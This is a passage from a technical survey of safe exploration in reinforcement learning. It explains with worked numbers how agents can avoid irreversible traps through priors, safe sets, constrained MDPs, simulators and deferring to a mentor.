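This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries the uncertain action again. Waiting doesn't change the calculation, because the agent learns nothing about that action by taking the familiar one. If the uncertain action starts giving reward at step 200, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on.

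The agent stops exploring even earlier than this example suggests. After a failure at step $n$, the probability that the action will ever yield a reward is $1/(n+3)$, and another trial can be worthwhile only if this probability is above 1/11. A failure at step 8 or later therefore ends exploration permanently. If the agent discounts by 1% per step instead of 10%, the threshold falls to 1/101, and exploration ends permanently only after a failure at step 98 or later.

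Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring, given what happens to agents that never stop. But the agent in this example stops because it is impatient. The uncertain action is harmless, apart from losing half a unit of reward each time it fails. A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't have to try everything, but whether it avoids the right things depends on its prior.

Stopping exploration early can also lose very little reward. Leike and colleagues compare a Bayes-optimal agent with Thompson sampling, which repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. In an instance of their bandit, one arm is known to give a reward of 0.99, and one of 100 other arms gives 1 while the rest give nothing. Over 100 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the known arm and has a regret of 1, while Thompson sampling searches for the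 arm that gives 1 and has a regret of about 50.

### Caution without a probability

A Bayes-optimal agent needs a probability for each danger. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that can act without one. Infra-Bayesianism is a framework for making decisions when an agent has no good grounds for assigning probabilities to some possibilities. The agent keeps those possibilities separate, calculates the expected reward of each action under each of them, and applies the max-min rule. It learns about everything else in the ordinary way.

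In their "trap bandit", one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the first arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000 on each pull. The reported regrets imply that this chance was 1% and that each run lasted 100 steps. The agent can still choose either arm after a catastrophe, so none of its actions is irreversible and the bandit contains no trap in the usual sense. The experiment tests caution about rare, very large losses.

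The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to the world being risky. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents whose prior for a risky world was either correct or badly wrong. Some of these were greedy, always choosing the action with the highest expected reward, and the others used Thompson sampling.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
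|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

In a risky world, each pull of the dangerous arm adds 9.6 to the expected regret. The median infra-Bayesian run included one such pull, before the agent had learned which arm was dangerous. The greedy agent with the wrong prior pulled the dangerous arm about 64 times in the median run. Even the cautious agents had a catastrophe in 4% of runs, because they had to pull an arm to learn which one to avoid.

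In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so this corresponds to choosing that arm in 99 of 100 pulls. The agent learned which arm gave the higher reward and then avoided it, because in a risky world that arm would be the dangerous one. It gave up more than half of the available reward to avoid a danger present in only about one world in a hundred.

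Whether the agent should give up this reward depends on the probability $w$ that a world is risky, which the agent declines to estimate. The higher-reward arm has an expected reward of $0.7 - 10w$ per pull and the other has 0.3, so avoiding the higher-reward arm makes sense only if $w$ is above 4%.

The wrong prior of 1% was below this threshold, although the true share was 99%. A prior of 10% would also have been far too low, but it would have given a Bayesian agent good reason to avoid the dangerous arm. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against confidently underestimating a danger, but weaker evidence against using probabilities at all.

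Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as a proof of concept. It handles only small sets of hypotheses and only problems in which the state doesn't change, and its regret still grows linearly. They leave planning over several steps for future work, so the agent can't yet represent an action that closes off later options.

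## What must an agent know beforehand to explore without permanent errors?

In both the trap bandit and Kosoy's argument about permanent traps, an agent can only find out which action is dangerous by trying one. Prior knowledge can help by making one of the possible environments unlikely, by letting the agent learn about an action without taking it, or by ensuring that mistakes don't last. But the agent usually gives up some reward for this protection, which fails if the knowledge is wrong.

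### Exploring only where a way home is likely

A careful skier in unfamiliar mountains avoids slopes that lead into a valley without a lift. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use this example to introduce a definition of safety as the ability to return. Their agent has a home state and a belief, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in. Its operator recalls it at a random time $T$, for example because fuel is running low. The agent's policy is $\delta$-safe if some return policy $\pi_r$ then gets it home with probability at least $\delta$:

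$$\max_{\pi_r}\; \Pr\left[\text{the agent reaches home from } S_T \text{ under } \pi_r\right] \ge \delta .$$

Here $S_T$ is the agent's state when the recall comes. The probability averages over the belief, the agent's path and the recall time.

A single return policy has to work in every environment the agent considers possible. Suppose the way home is up in one environment and left in another, and the agent can't tell which one it is in. Both environments have a way home, but the agent doesn't know which to take, so it faces Kosoy's problem again on the return trip.

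Averaging the possible environments doesn't work either. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner assigns a 50% probability to wriggling always freeing it from under the sofa and a 50% probability to wriggling never freeing it. In the averaged environment, each wriggle succeeds half the time, so the robot would be certain to get out eventually, when its real chance is 50%.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. They instead use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. This condition uses the averaged environment but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move. In the sofa example, the penalty is 0.5 per wriggle and the robot needs two wriggles on average, so the estimated chance of escape drops from 1 to 0. The true chance is 0.5, so the condition is too strict here. It can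 reject safe plans, but it never accepts an unsafe one as long as the agent's belief is right.

They tested the method on a simulated rover, using a terrain model of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. An explorer with no safety condition soon got stuck in one. Moldovan and Abbeel measured what each rover learned by how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps:

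| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The most cautious rover learned more than twice as much as the reckless one, because a rover stuck in a crater learns little else. Among the cautious rovers, however, those that accepted more risk learned much more. Requiring a 100% chance of return made exploration impossible.

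The rover could be cautious and still explore because it had height measurements from orbit and could judge the terrain ahead from a distance. An agent in Kosoy's problem has no such information beforehand, so it could not meet even the 70% requirement.

The 98% chance of return also applies to each plan, not to the whole mission. The algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats the rover's current position as the new home. If the rover took the full 2% risk on 50 independent occasions, its chance of getting through all of them would be only 36%.

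### How a safe set grows

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, limit the chance of an unsafe step over the whole run. Their agent knows exactly where each move leads, but not which places are safe. Each state has an unknown safety value, which must stay above a threshold $h$. The agent starts in a small set of states that it knows to be safe, and it knows that the safety value changes only gradually from one state to the next. The algorithm, SafeMDP, enlarges the safe set in rounds:

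1. It measures the safety value where it is and calculates a lower limit $l(s')$ for each state $s'$ in the current safe set.
2. It classifies a state $s$ as safe if some $s'$ in the set satisfies $l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$, where $d$ is the distance between the two and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the safety value can change.
3. It adds only those states that it can reach from the current set in one move and from which it can return through safe states.
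4. It travels along a safe path to the state where a new measurement could enlarge the set and where it is most uncertain, and then repeats the process.

Suppose a rover on a straight track must stay where its radio signal is at least 1. It knows that the signal changes by at most 0.2 per metre and that its readings are accurate to within 0.1. At the start it reads 1.5, so the true signal is at least 1.4 and every place within 2 metres is safe. It moves 2 metres, reads 1.5 again and extends the safe set to 4 metres from the start. At 4 metres it reads 1.3, which adds one more metre. At 5 metres the true signal is 1.15. No number of readings there could show that the whole next metre is safe, so the rover stops.

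The return condition also limits where the rover can go. Suppose the track drops at 3 metres over a ledge that the rover can drive down but not up. Even though the signal is strong enough below the ledge, the rover has to stay above it unless it knows another safe way back.

The signal might be excellent beyond the gap, from 7 metres onwards, but the rover never finds out. With weaker prior knowledge, it could explore even less. If it knew only that the signal changes by at most 0.5 per metre, it could not leave the starting point, because the signal one metre away might be as low as 0.9.

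Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, it also finds every state that an agent with slightly imprecise measurements could safely reach. The theorem assumes that the signal changes gradually, which would be false if the signal dropped suddenly behind a rock.

The researchers also tested the algorithm on a terrain model of Mars, using a 120 by 70 metre area with a crater in one corner. It explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. A version that checked slopes but not return paths soon reached a place with no safe way out. A version without safety requirements drove over the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. They tuned the terrain model to this map and used narrower margins of error than the theorem prescribes, so the theorem's guarantee didn't fully apply to the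 successful run.

Within such a safe set, the agent can travel between any two states without leaving the set. The set is therefore itself a communicating environment, so the diameter-based theory applies there again.

### Practising in a harmless place

SafeMDP requires the agent to know where every move leads. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) drops this requirement. The paper compares its agent to the tightrope walker Philippe Petit, who could prepare for a walk between two skyscrapers by practising on a rope a few feet off the ground. If the two ropes behave alike, he can learn what he needs to know about the high one without stepping onto it.

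The Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) algorithm receives a list of analogies. For any two state-action pairs, the list gives a limit on how much their transition probabilities can differ once the corresponding next states are matched. Much like UCRL2, ASE plans an optimistic route to high reward, but it follows the route only if every action on it is in the safe set. Otherwise, it tries similar actions within the safe set until it can show that the missing ones are safe. It adds an action to the safe set only after establishing a return path.

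Kosoy's argument depends on the agent not knowing which environment it is in. The agent could learn this by analogy from a practice room where both actions work as they do in the real environment, but with harmless consequences.

The agent also has to know the smallest probability that any possible outcome can have. If that minimum is 5%, the chance of missing a particular outcome in 200 independent trials is about 1 in 29,000. Without a minimum, an action that has led somewhere safe a million times could still have a tiny chance of ending in disaster. The analogies also have to be close enough that, for actions on the return path, the transition probabilities differ by at most a quarter of the minimum in total, or 1.25 percentage points in this example.

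Under these and some further assumptions, Roderick and colleagues prove that ASE has a high probability of never taking a dangerous action, even in an endless run. They stress that this is much stronger than a high probability of safety at each step. The agent also does clearly worse than the best safe policy on only a limited number of steps.

"Best safe policy" here means the best policy among those that stay where the agent can get back to its starting area without danger. This excludes a policy that goes through a one-way door to a highly rewarding room, even if nothing in the room is dangerous, so the agent doesn't have to match the reward it could earn there.

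In two simulated games, ASE's safety check kept it from reaching any dangerous states. Three standard learning methods had the same analogies but used them only to learn faster. In a grid world with islands surrounded by danger, they reached an average of 85, 915 and 5,016 dangerous states. The method that averaged 85 explores optimistically but concentrates on promising routes, so it reached far fewer dangerous states than the method that averaged 5,016, which tries everything.

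### A known safe policy with some risk to spare

In the safe-default problem, no agent could guarantee a regret below $T/4$. But *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents an agent that also starts with a safe policy and achieves sublinear regret without violating its safety limit.

A constrained MDP gives every action a cost as well as a reward, and sets a limit $\tau$ on the expected total cost. Liu and colleagues divide time into $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, each with a fresh start. The agent knows one policy whose expected cost $c^0$ is below the limit, and the slack is the difference $\tau - c^0$. Regret compares the agent with the best policy that respects the limit.

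Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, repeats the known policy until its estimates are good enough to consider others. It then looks at all policies that would stay within the limit even if costs were as high as the data allow, and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward. As the agent collects data, the margins of error shrink and more policies qualify. With high probability, every policy it runs respects the limit, and its regret is at most of the order of

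$$\frac{H^3}{\tau-c^0}\sqrt{S^3AK} \;+\; \frac{H^5S^3A}{\min\{(\tau-c^0)^2,\;\tau-c^0\}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms.

Suppose the limit is 0.01 expected crashes per episode and the known policy averages 0.005. The slack is then 0.005, so the agent can add up to 0.005 expected crashes per episode by trying new things. If the known policy averaged 0.0095, the slack would be ten times smaller, which would make the first term of the bound ten times larger and the second a hundred times larger.

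"Safe" in this sense permits crashes. An agent could cause an average of 100 crashes over 10,000 episodes and still have zero violation, because the limit applies to the expected cost per episode. The designer can't set the limit to zero, because costs are never negative and the known policy must cost strictly less than the limit. The theory thus avoids the $T/4$ bound partly by allowing a small risk and partly by assuming that a crash in one episode doesn't affect the next. That assumption fails if a crash kills a passenger, because the real world doesn't reset between episodes.

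The bound is also very loose for runs of realistic length. With ten states, ten actions, ten steps per episode and a slack of 0.5, it falls below the highest possible regret only after about a billion episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

If the agent knows only that a safe policy with cost $c^0$ exists, but not what it is, it can't rule out violations. Liu and colleagues give a second algorithm for this case, whose total violation stays below a fixed number however long it runs. But this total is net, so cautious episodes can cancel out earlier violations. Such cancelling makes sense for a fuel budget but not for injuries. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter count, which adds up every excess above a limit on each step's average cost, without cancelling. Without a known safe policy, its algorithm's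 total violation grows with $\sqrt{K}$ in the worst case, but much more slowly if safe and unsafe actions have clearly different costs.

### The price of safety

A known policy with very little slack slows learning down, but the agent may be able to find a safer one and start again from there. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, use this idea in a setting where rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes. Let $d$ be the slack of the known policy and $\rho$ the largest slack that any policy has. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a slack of at least $\rho/2$, while respecting the limit, and then uses it as its new safe policy. Over $T$ episodes, its regret is of the order of

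$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho}+\frac{1}{d\rho},$$

and they prove that no algorithm that always respects the limit can do better, apart from logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the problem.

Suppose $d = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.1$. Over a million episodes, the two terms come to 10,000 and 1,000. An agent that kept relying on the original policy would have a bound of about $\sqrt{T}/d$, or 100,000. The poor starting policy adds only a fixed amount to the bound, which matters less as the run gets longer.

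The lost reward is unavoidable because an agent with little slack can experiment only rarely. In the proof, two actions look promising, but only one is safe to use freely, and the agent doesn't know which. To be safe in either case, it can choose these actions only a fraction $d/\rho$ of the time, about 10% in this example. Each trial yields information of the order of $\rho^2$, so an episode provides about $d\rho$ on average. The agent therefore needs about $1/(d\rho)$ episodes to tell the actions apart, and it loses reward in each of them.

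MA-OPS keeps its expected cost within the limit by choosing randomly between a known policy and a new one before each episode. Suppose the limit is 1, the known policy costs at most 0.5, and the new policy might cost as much as 3. The algorithm runs the known policy with probability 80% and the new one with probability 20%, because $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1$. Zuo and Stradi count this as zero violation. But when the new policy is chosen, the expected cost of that episode may be three times the limit. This is acceptable if the cost is electricity, but much less so if it is the risk of a fatal accident.

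A limit on every step comes closer to the everyday meaning of safety. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) gives an algorithm that meets such a limit with high probability. The agent works backwards from the end of the episode and permits an action only if every state it might lead to has a safe continuation. The agent must know some safe routes in advance to get through the first episode safely. It also needs a list of the states each action can lead to, but not their probabilities. If the list omits a dangerous state, the agent may end up there, and if it includes one that the action never leads to, the agent may reject the best action forever.

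Other recent guarantees also depend on detailed knowledge. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) assumes that the environment's dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly and that the agent knows how fast they can change. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) samples several plausible models of the environment and accepts a policy only if it stays within the limit by a margin in all of them. When the agent knows a safe policy but not its cost, it can start by repeating that policy to estimate the slack, as in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

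All these guarantees can fail with a small probability, which may add up over time. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that the policies the agent tries in $T$ rounds of learning are all safe with probability at least $1 - T\delta$. Guaranteeing at most a 1% chance of failure over 10,000 rounds therefore requires a $\delta$ of one in a million or less.

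### Simulators, logged data and resets

An agent trained in a simulator can fall into a trap thousands of times without doing damage, so Kosoy's argument doesn't apply to its training. It still needs many trials, especially if the final policy must respect a limit exactly. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), an agent needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best if the policy may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, the number rises to about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, where $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay within the limit. With ten steps per episode ($H = 10$) and a margin of 1 ($\zeta = 1$), that is 100 times as many. These guarantees cover only the final policy, so the agent may violate the limit many times during training.

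Some of this extra work is unavoidable even with a perfect simulator. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) proves that the number of samples needed to find an exactly safe policy can grow with the inverse square of the available slack, even when all rewards are zero. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a similar lower bound for near-optimal policies judged by average reward over an endless run.

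An inaccurate simulator can represent a trap as a minor delay. In a simulated flat where each wriggle has a one in ten chance of success, the robot learns that getting stuck loses it about 6 units of reward. If the real sofa has no way out, the robot will take a risk that it would have avoided with a correct model. Even a simulator whose probabilities are all accurate to within 0.1 percentage points may include a one-in-a-thousand chance of escape where there is none.

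Small errors also add up during a run. Suppose the real flat has a 0.1% chance at each step of doing something the simulator would not have done. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one such difference is about 10%. A policy that never failed in the simulator could therefore fail in up to 10% of real runs. Safety margins help if the designer knows roughly how large the errors are. Turchetta and colleagues, for example, treated slopes above 25 degrees as unsafe for a rover that could climb 30. But such a margin does not protect against a danger that the simulator leaves out. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations after deployment, however carefully their designers train them.

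An agent can learn from logged data from people or earlier machines without any new trials. In *LexiSafe* (2026), the guarantee on safety violations depends mainly on the size of the model, the amount of data and how well the data cover what the new policy does. If a robot never went near the sofa, an agent can't learn what happens underneath it from that robot's logs, even if they contain a million steps. When the logs do include accidents, the agent is learning from damage that has already happened to someone else.

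The guarantees of Liu and colleagues depend on resets, which make errors temporary. *Learning to Undo* (2025) proposes a related method that lets the agent explicitly roll back a poor decision. Rolling back works for a computer game or a file with a backup copy, because restoring the saved state restores everything that matters. If a robot breaks a vase and then returns to its charging station, it has reset its own position, but the vase is still broken.

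### What can still go wrong

| What the agent has or knows | What it gains | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Good probabilities for the possible environments (Moldovan and Abbeel) | Each plan leaves a high chance of getting home | The probabilities are wrong, or small risks add up over many plans |
| A safe start, the result of every move and a limit on how fast safety changes (Turchetta and colleagues) | It very probably never enters an unsafe state and explores almost everything it can safely reach | Safety changes more abruptly than assumed |
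| A safe start, reliable analogies and a minimum probability for every outcome (Roderick and colleagues) | It very probably never takes a dangerous action, even in an endless run | An analogy is false, or a dangerous outcome is rarer than the assumed minimum |
| A safe policy with slack, and a fresh start for each episode (Liu and colleagues; Zuo and Stradi) | Expected cost very probably stays within the limit in every episode, and regret is sublinear | The limit permits occasional accidents, and some of them are permanent |
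| Some safe routes and all possible next states (Shi and colleagues) | Every step very probably stays within the limit | The list of next states is incomplete |
| A simulator | Mistakes in training do no damage | The real environment differs from the simulated one |
| Logged data | It needs no new trials | The data don't cover a situation that the new policy gets into |
| Resets | Each mistake lasts for one episode at most | The reset doesn't undo all the damage |

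## Can asking for help replace dangerous trials?

Most of the protections so far depend on what a designer gives the agent before it starts. An agent can also learn during the run by asking a mentor, a person or system that shows it an action or takes one on its behalf. In each of Kosoy's two environments, one action earns a reward of 1 per step and the other leads into a trap. The agent needs to ask only once, by letting a mentor who knows which environment they are in make the first decision, and then repeats the mentor's action at every later step. Its regret is then zero in both environments, whereas without a mentor its expected regret was at least $T/2$ in one of them.

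Kosoy argues that if people can already do a task, they know how to avoid its traps. Much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to specify formally, so it may be easier to let the agent ask. But an agent that asks at every step needs constant supervision and never does better than its mentor, so a useful method must also determine when the agent can stop asking.

### When the agent can act alone

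In Kosoy's method, delegative reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a finite list of $N$ hypotheses. Each describes a possible environment together with the way the mentor would behave in it, and one of them has to be true. The mentor must meet two conditions in every state:

- The mentor never takes an action that lowers the reward achievable in the long run, and so never enters a trap.
- The mentor takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability above some $\varepsilon$.

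A mentor can meet both conditions and still be bad at the task. In a bandit problem, no arm leads into a trap, so a mentor who picks at random among ten arms meets both conditions for any $\varepsilon$ below 10%. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would have linear regret.

The agent therefore makes its own plans. At regular intervals, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action only if the mentor might take it in the current state under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. Otherwise, it delegates the decision to the mentor and updates its beliefs. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

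This test keeps the agent out of traps as long as the true hypothesis stays on the list. Under the true hypothesis, the mentor has zero probability of taking an action that leads into a trap, so any such action would fail the test. The agent can take an action that passes the test even if it has never seen the mentor take it.

Kosoy measures regret against the best policy from the start of the run, so the full loss from falling into a trap counts. Each step has $\gamma$ times the weight of the one before, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the horizon. Regret grows at most as the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the number of delegations at most as the 1/4 power. For a horizon of a million steps, ignoring constants, these bounds are about 32,000 for regret and about 32 for delegations.

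The constants can be large, because the regret bound also grows slightly faster than $N^{3/2}$. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and an $\varepsilon$ of 10%, the horizon must be at least 46 million steps for the bound to fall below the highest possible regret, even if Kosoy's unspecified constant is 1. A longer list of hypotheses would weaken the bound further, but a short list is less likely to contain the true environment and a correct description of how the mentor behaves there.

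### Asking in order to learn

Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee, an agent that considers every computable environment, for cases where no such list is available. They had proved that an agent that keeps trying everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated, so Mentee explores only by deferring to a mentor. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs.

Mentee is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from doing so. Its probability of deferring at a given step is

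$$\beta = \frac{q_1}{1\cdot 2} + \frac{q_2}{2\cdot 3} + \frac{q_3}{3\cdot 4} + \dots,$$

leaving aside a small adjustment at the start of the run. Here $q_m$ is a score between 0 and 1 for a period of $m$ steps with the mentor. To calculate it, Mentee takes the information that it expects to gain from such a period now, and the amounts that it expected at each of the previous $m-1$ steps. It multiplies each amount by $\eta/m$, where the constant $\eta$ sets how readily it defers, caps each result at 1 and takes the average. Periods of one step account for half of the total weight, periods of two steps for a sixth and periods of three steps for a twelfth. Longer periods count for less but never for nothing, so Mentee can also learn things that take the mentor many steps to show.

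Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. By the time it rarely defers, it can predict accurately what would happen if the mentor took over, so it would change its behaviour if it kept earning less than the mentor would. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and it may do better.

Like asymptotic optimality, this standard applies from whatever state the agent has reached, so Mentee still meets it after falling into a trap. Mentee can also enter a dangerous state when it acts on its own beliefs, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only its exploration is safe.

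Mentee also learns less from its mentor's caution than Kosoy's agent does, because Mentee's beliefs about the mentor are independent of its beliefs about the environment. If Mentee controlled a robot whose owner always steered it around the sofa, it would learn the owner's habit but wouldn't conclude that the sofa is dangerous. In Kosoy's model, each hypothesis links an environment to the mentor's behaviour in it, so the agent can learn about the environment from what the mentor avoids.

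Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Some cells gave a reward of 1 with probability 75%, and others were traps that gave −30 at every step forever. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than its mentor and three agents that explored on their own, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

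The test favoured Mentee in one respect. Mentee's prior gave every cell a 25% chance of being a trap, which lowers the expected reward of an unvisited cell by 7.5 per step, while even the best cells give an average reward of only 0.75. Its own reward estimates therefore strongly discouraged it from entering cells that the mentor had not shown it. With a prior that made traps seem rare, it might have entered one while pursuing reward.

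A mentor who could recognise all dangerous actions could veto them, and Cohen and colleagues consider this the better solution where it works. But people avoid many complicated and unfamiliar courses of action that they would not recognise as dangerous. Ebtekar and Cohen similarly point out that a mentor who takes over only needs to know one safe action.

Ebtekar and Cohen's own agent builds on this approach and expects that unfamiliar plans might lead to huge losses. It yields to a mentor whenever it expects its own plan to be worth −1 or less, although real rewards are never negative. It also yields at random times to explore. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does nearly as well as the best of its mentors would from the same position, in all but about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. For a million steps, that allows about 10,000 exceptions. They also prove that the agent's own plans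 never cause an event with a short enough description before a mentor has caused it. Once a mentor has broken a vase, however, this theorem no longer rules out the agent breaking one.

The agent hands control to a mentor less and less often, but the decline is slow. Under the theorem's schedule, with a discount of 1% per step, the agent at step one million has a 1% chance per step of starting a period with a mentor, and each period lasts about 230 steps. A mentor is therefore still in control about 70% of the time. By step one billion, the share falls to about a quarter.

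### Limiting the total risk

An agent that matches its mentor in the limit may still have a high chance of catastrophe on the way there. The stricter goal that Plaut and colleagues set in their 2024 paper addresses this by limiting the total chance of catastrophe. Let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, given that no catastrophe has happened before. The probability of getting through the whole run is the product of these numbers. Regret here is the difference between the product for the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ and the product for the agent:

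$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t).$$

This difference has to approach zero as $T$ grows. To keep the total extra risk below 1% over a million steps, the agent can add an average risk of only about one in 100 million per step. Risk accumulates during a run, so a longer run can have a smaller total only if the designer makes the agent more cautious from the start.

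The agent never observes these probabilities. A driver who gets home safely does not find out how likely a crash was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

$$\left|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

The left side is the difference in risk between doing what the mentor would do in state $s$ and copying what the mentor did in state $s'$. This difference is at most $L$ times the distance between the states. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, the assumption would hold only if the agent's description of the X-rays placed the two spots far apart.

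Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks for help in only a vanishing share of steps, there are cases where it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one. They represent all possible situations as points on a line from 0 to 1, which they divide into sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about which action is safe in the others.

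Suppose there are 10,000 sections, $L$ is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong about half the time there. A wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%.

The mentor's policy in this example has no pattern for the agent to learn. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn by standard methods if mistakes were harmless. For example, if the policy is "brake if the car in front is closer than a certain distance", the agent only has to find the distance. For a class like this, the situations also must not be concentrated too heavily at a few points, or an opponent could keep choosing distances close to the one the agent is looking for.

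### From familiar situations to low regret

The 2024 paper ended with an open question. Can an agent in an environment with irreversible actions and no resets achieve sublinear regret while asking for help in a vanishing share of steps? In their 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues prove that it can, under the same kinds of assumptions. They start with a standard learning method and adapt it in three steps, which they call reductions:

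1. The standard method predicts the mentor's action and hears the right answer after every step. The new agent asks only at random steps, $k$ times on average, and learns only from those answers. If the standard method makes a certain number of mistakes in $k$ steps, the new agent makes at most about $T/k$ times as many over the whole run.
2. The agent then adds a familiarity test. Before taking the action it has predicted, it looks for a stored state within distance $\varepsilon$ where the mentor took that same action. If there is none, it asks, does what the mentor would do, and stores the state. By local generalization, a mistake that passes the test adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk.
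3. The same agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. It loses at most 1 for each mistake, plus whatever it loses by ending up in worse states than the mentor would. That second loss is at most $T$ times the total extra risk.

Suppose the run has a million steps and a single number describes each state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks about 32,000 random questions and makes about 32 mistakes. The familiarity threshold is 0.001, so the mistakes add about 0.03 to the total risk. Multiplying this by a million steps gives a regret of about 32,000. The familiarity test adds only about 1,000 questions.

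In general, the numbers of questions and the regret both grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. For a million steps, the rates give:

| Dimensions | Questions, and also regret | Familiarity threshold | Total extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 316,000 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 530,000 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

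With ten dimensions, the agent asks for help in more than half of all steps and is still poorly protected, with an extra risk of 0.53. Reducing the extra risk to 1% would take 100 million steps in one dimension and $10^{44}$ in ten. These are upper bounds, so an agent may do better in a particular environment. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are barely sublinear when $n$ is large and suggest that earlier examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

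The result of Plaut and colleagues still goes beyond Kosoy's, because their agent may never see the same state twice. Kosoy's agent has a finite number of states, so on a long enough run it could ask about every one of them. Plaut and colleagues also count the full loss from a trap, because they measure the agent's regret against a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. If the mentor would have gone to "heaven" and the agent went to "hell", the agent's regret is $T-1$.

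### Letting a helper run the trial

A helper can be useful without knowing the right action. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), Maillard and colleagues let the learner specify a policy and ask for a roll-out, a trial run that shows where the policy leads. Over $T$ steps in a large class of multichain MDPs, their algorithm has what they call active regret on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ and uses about $\log T$ steps of roll-outs. Ignoring constants, if $T$ is a million, the regret is about 1,000 and the roll-outs take about 14 steps.

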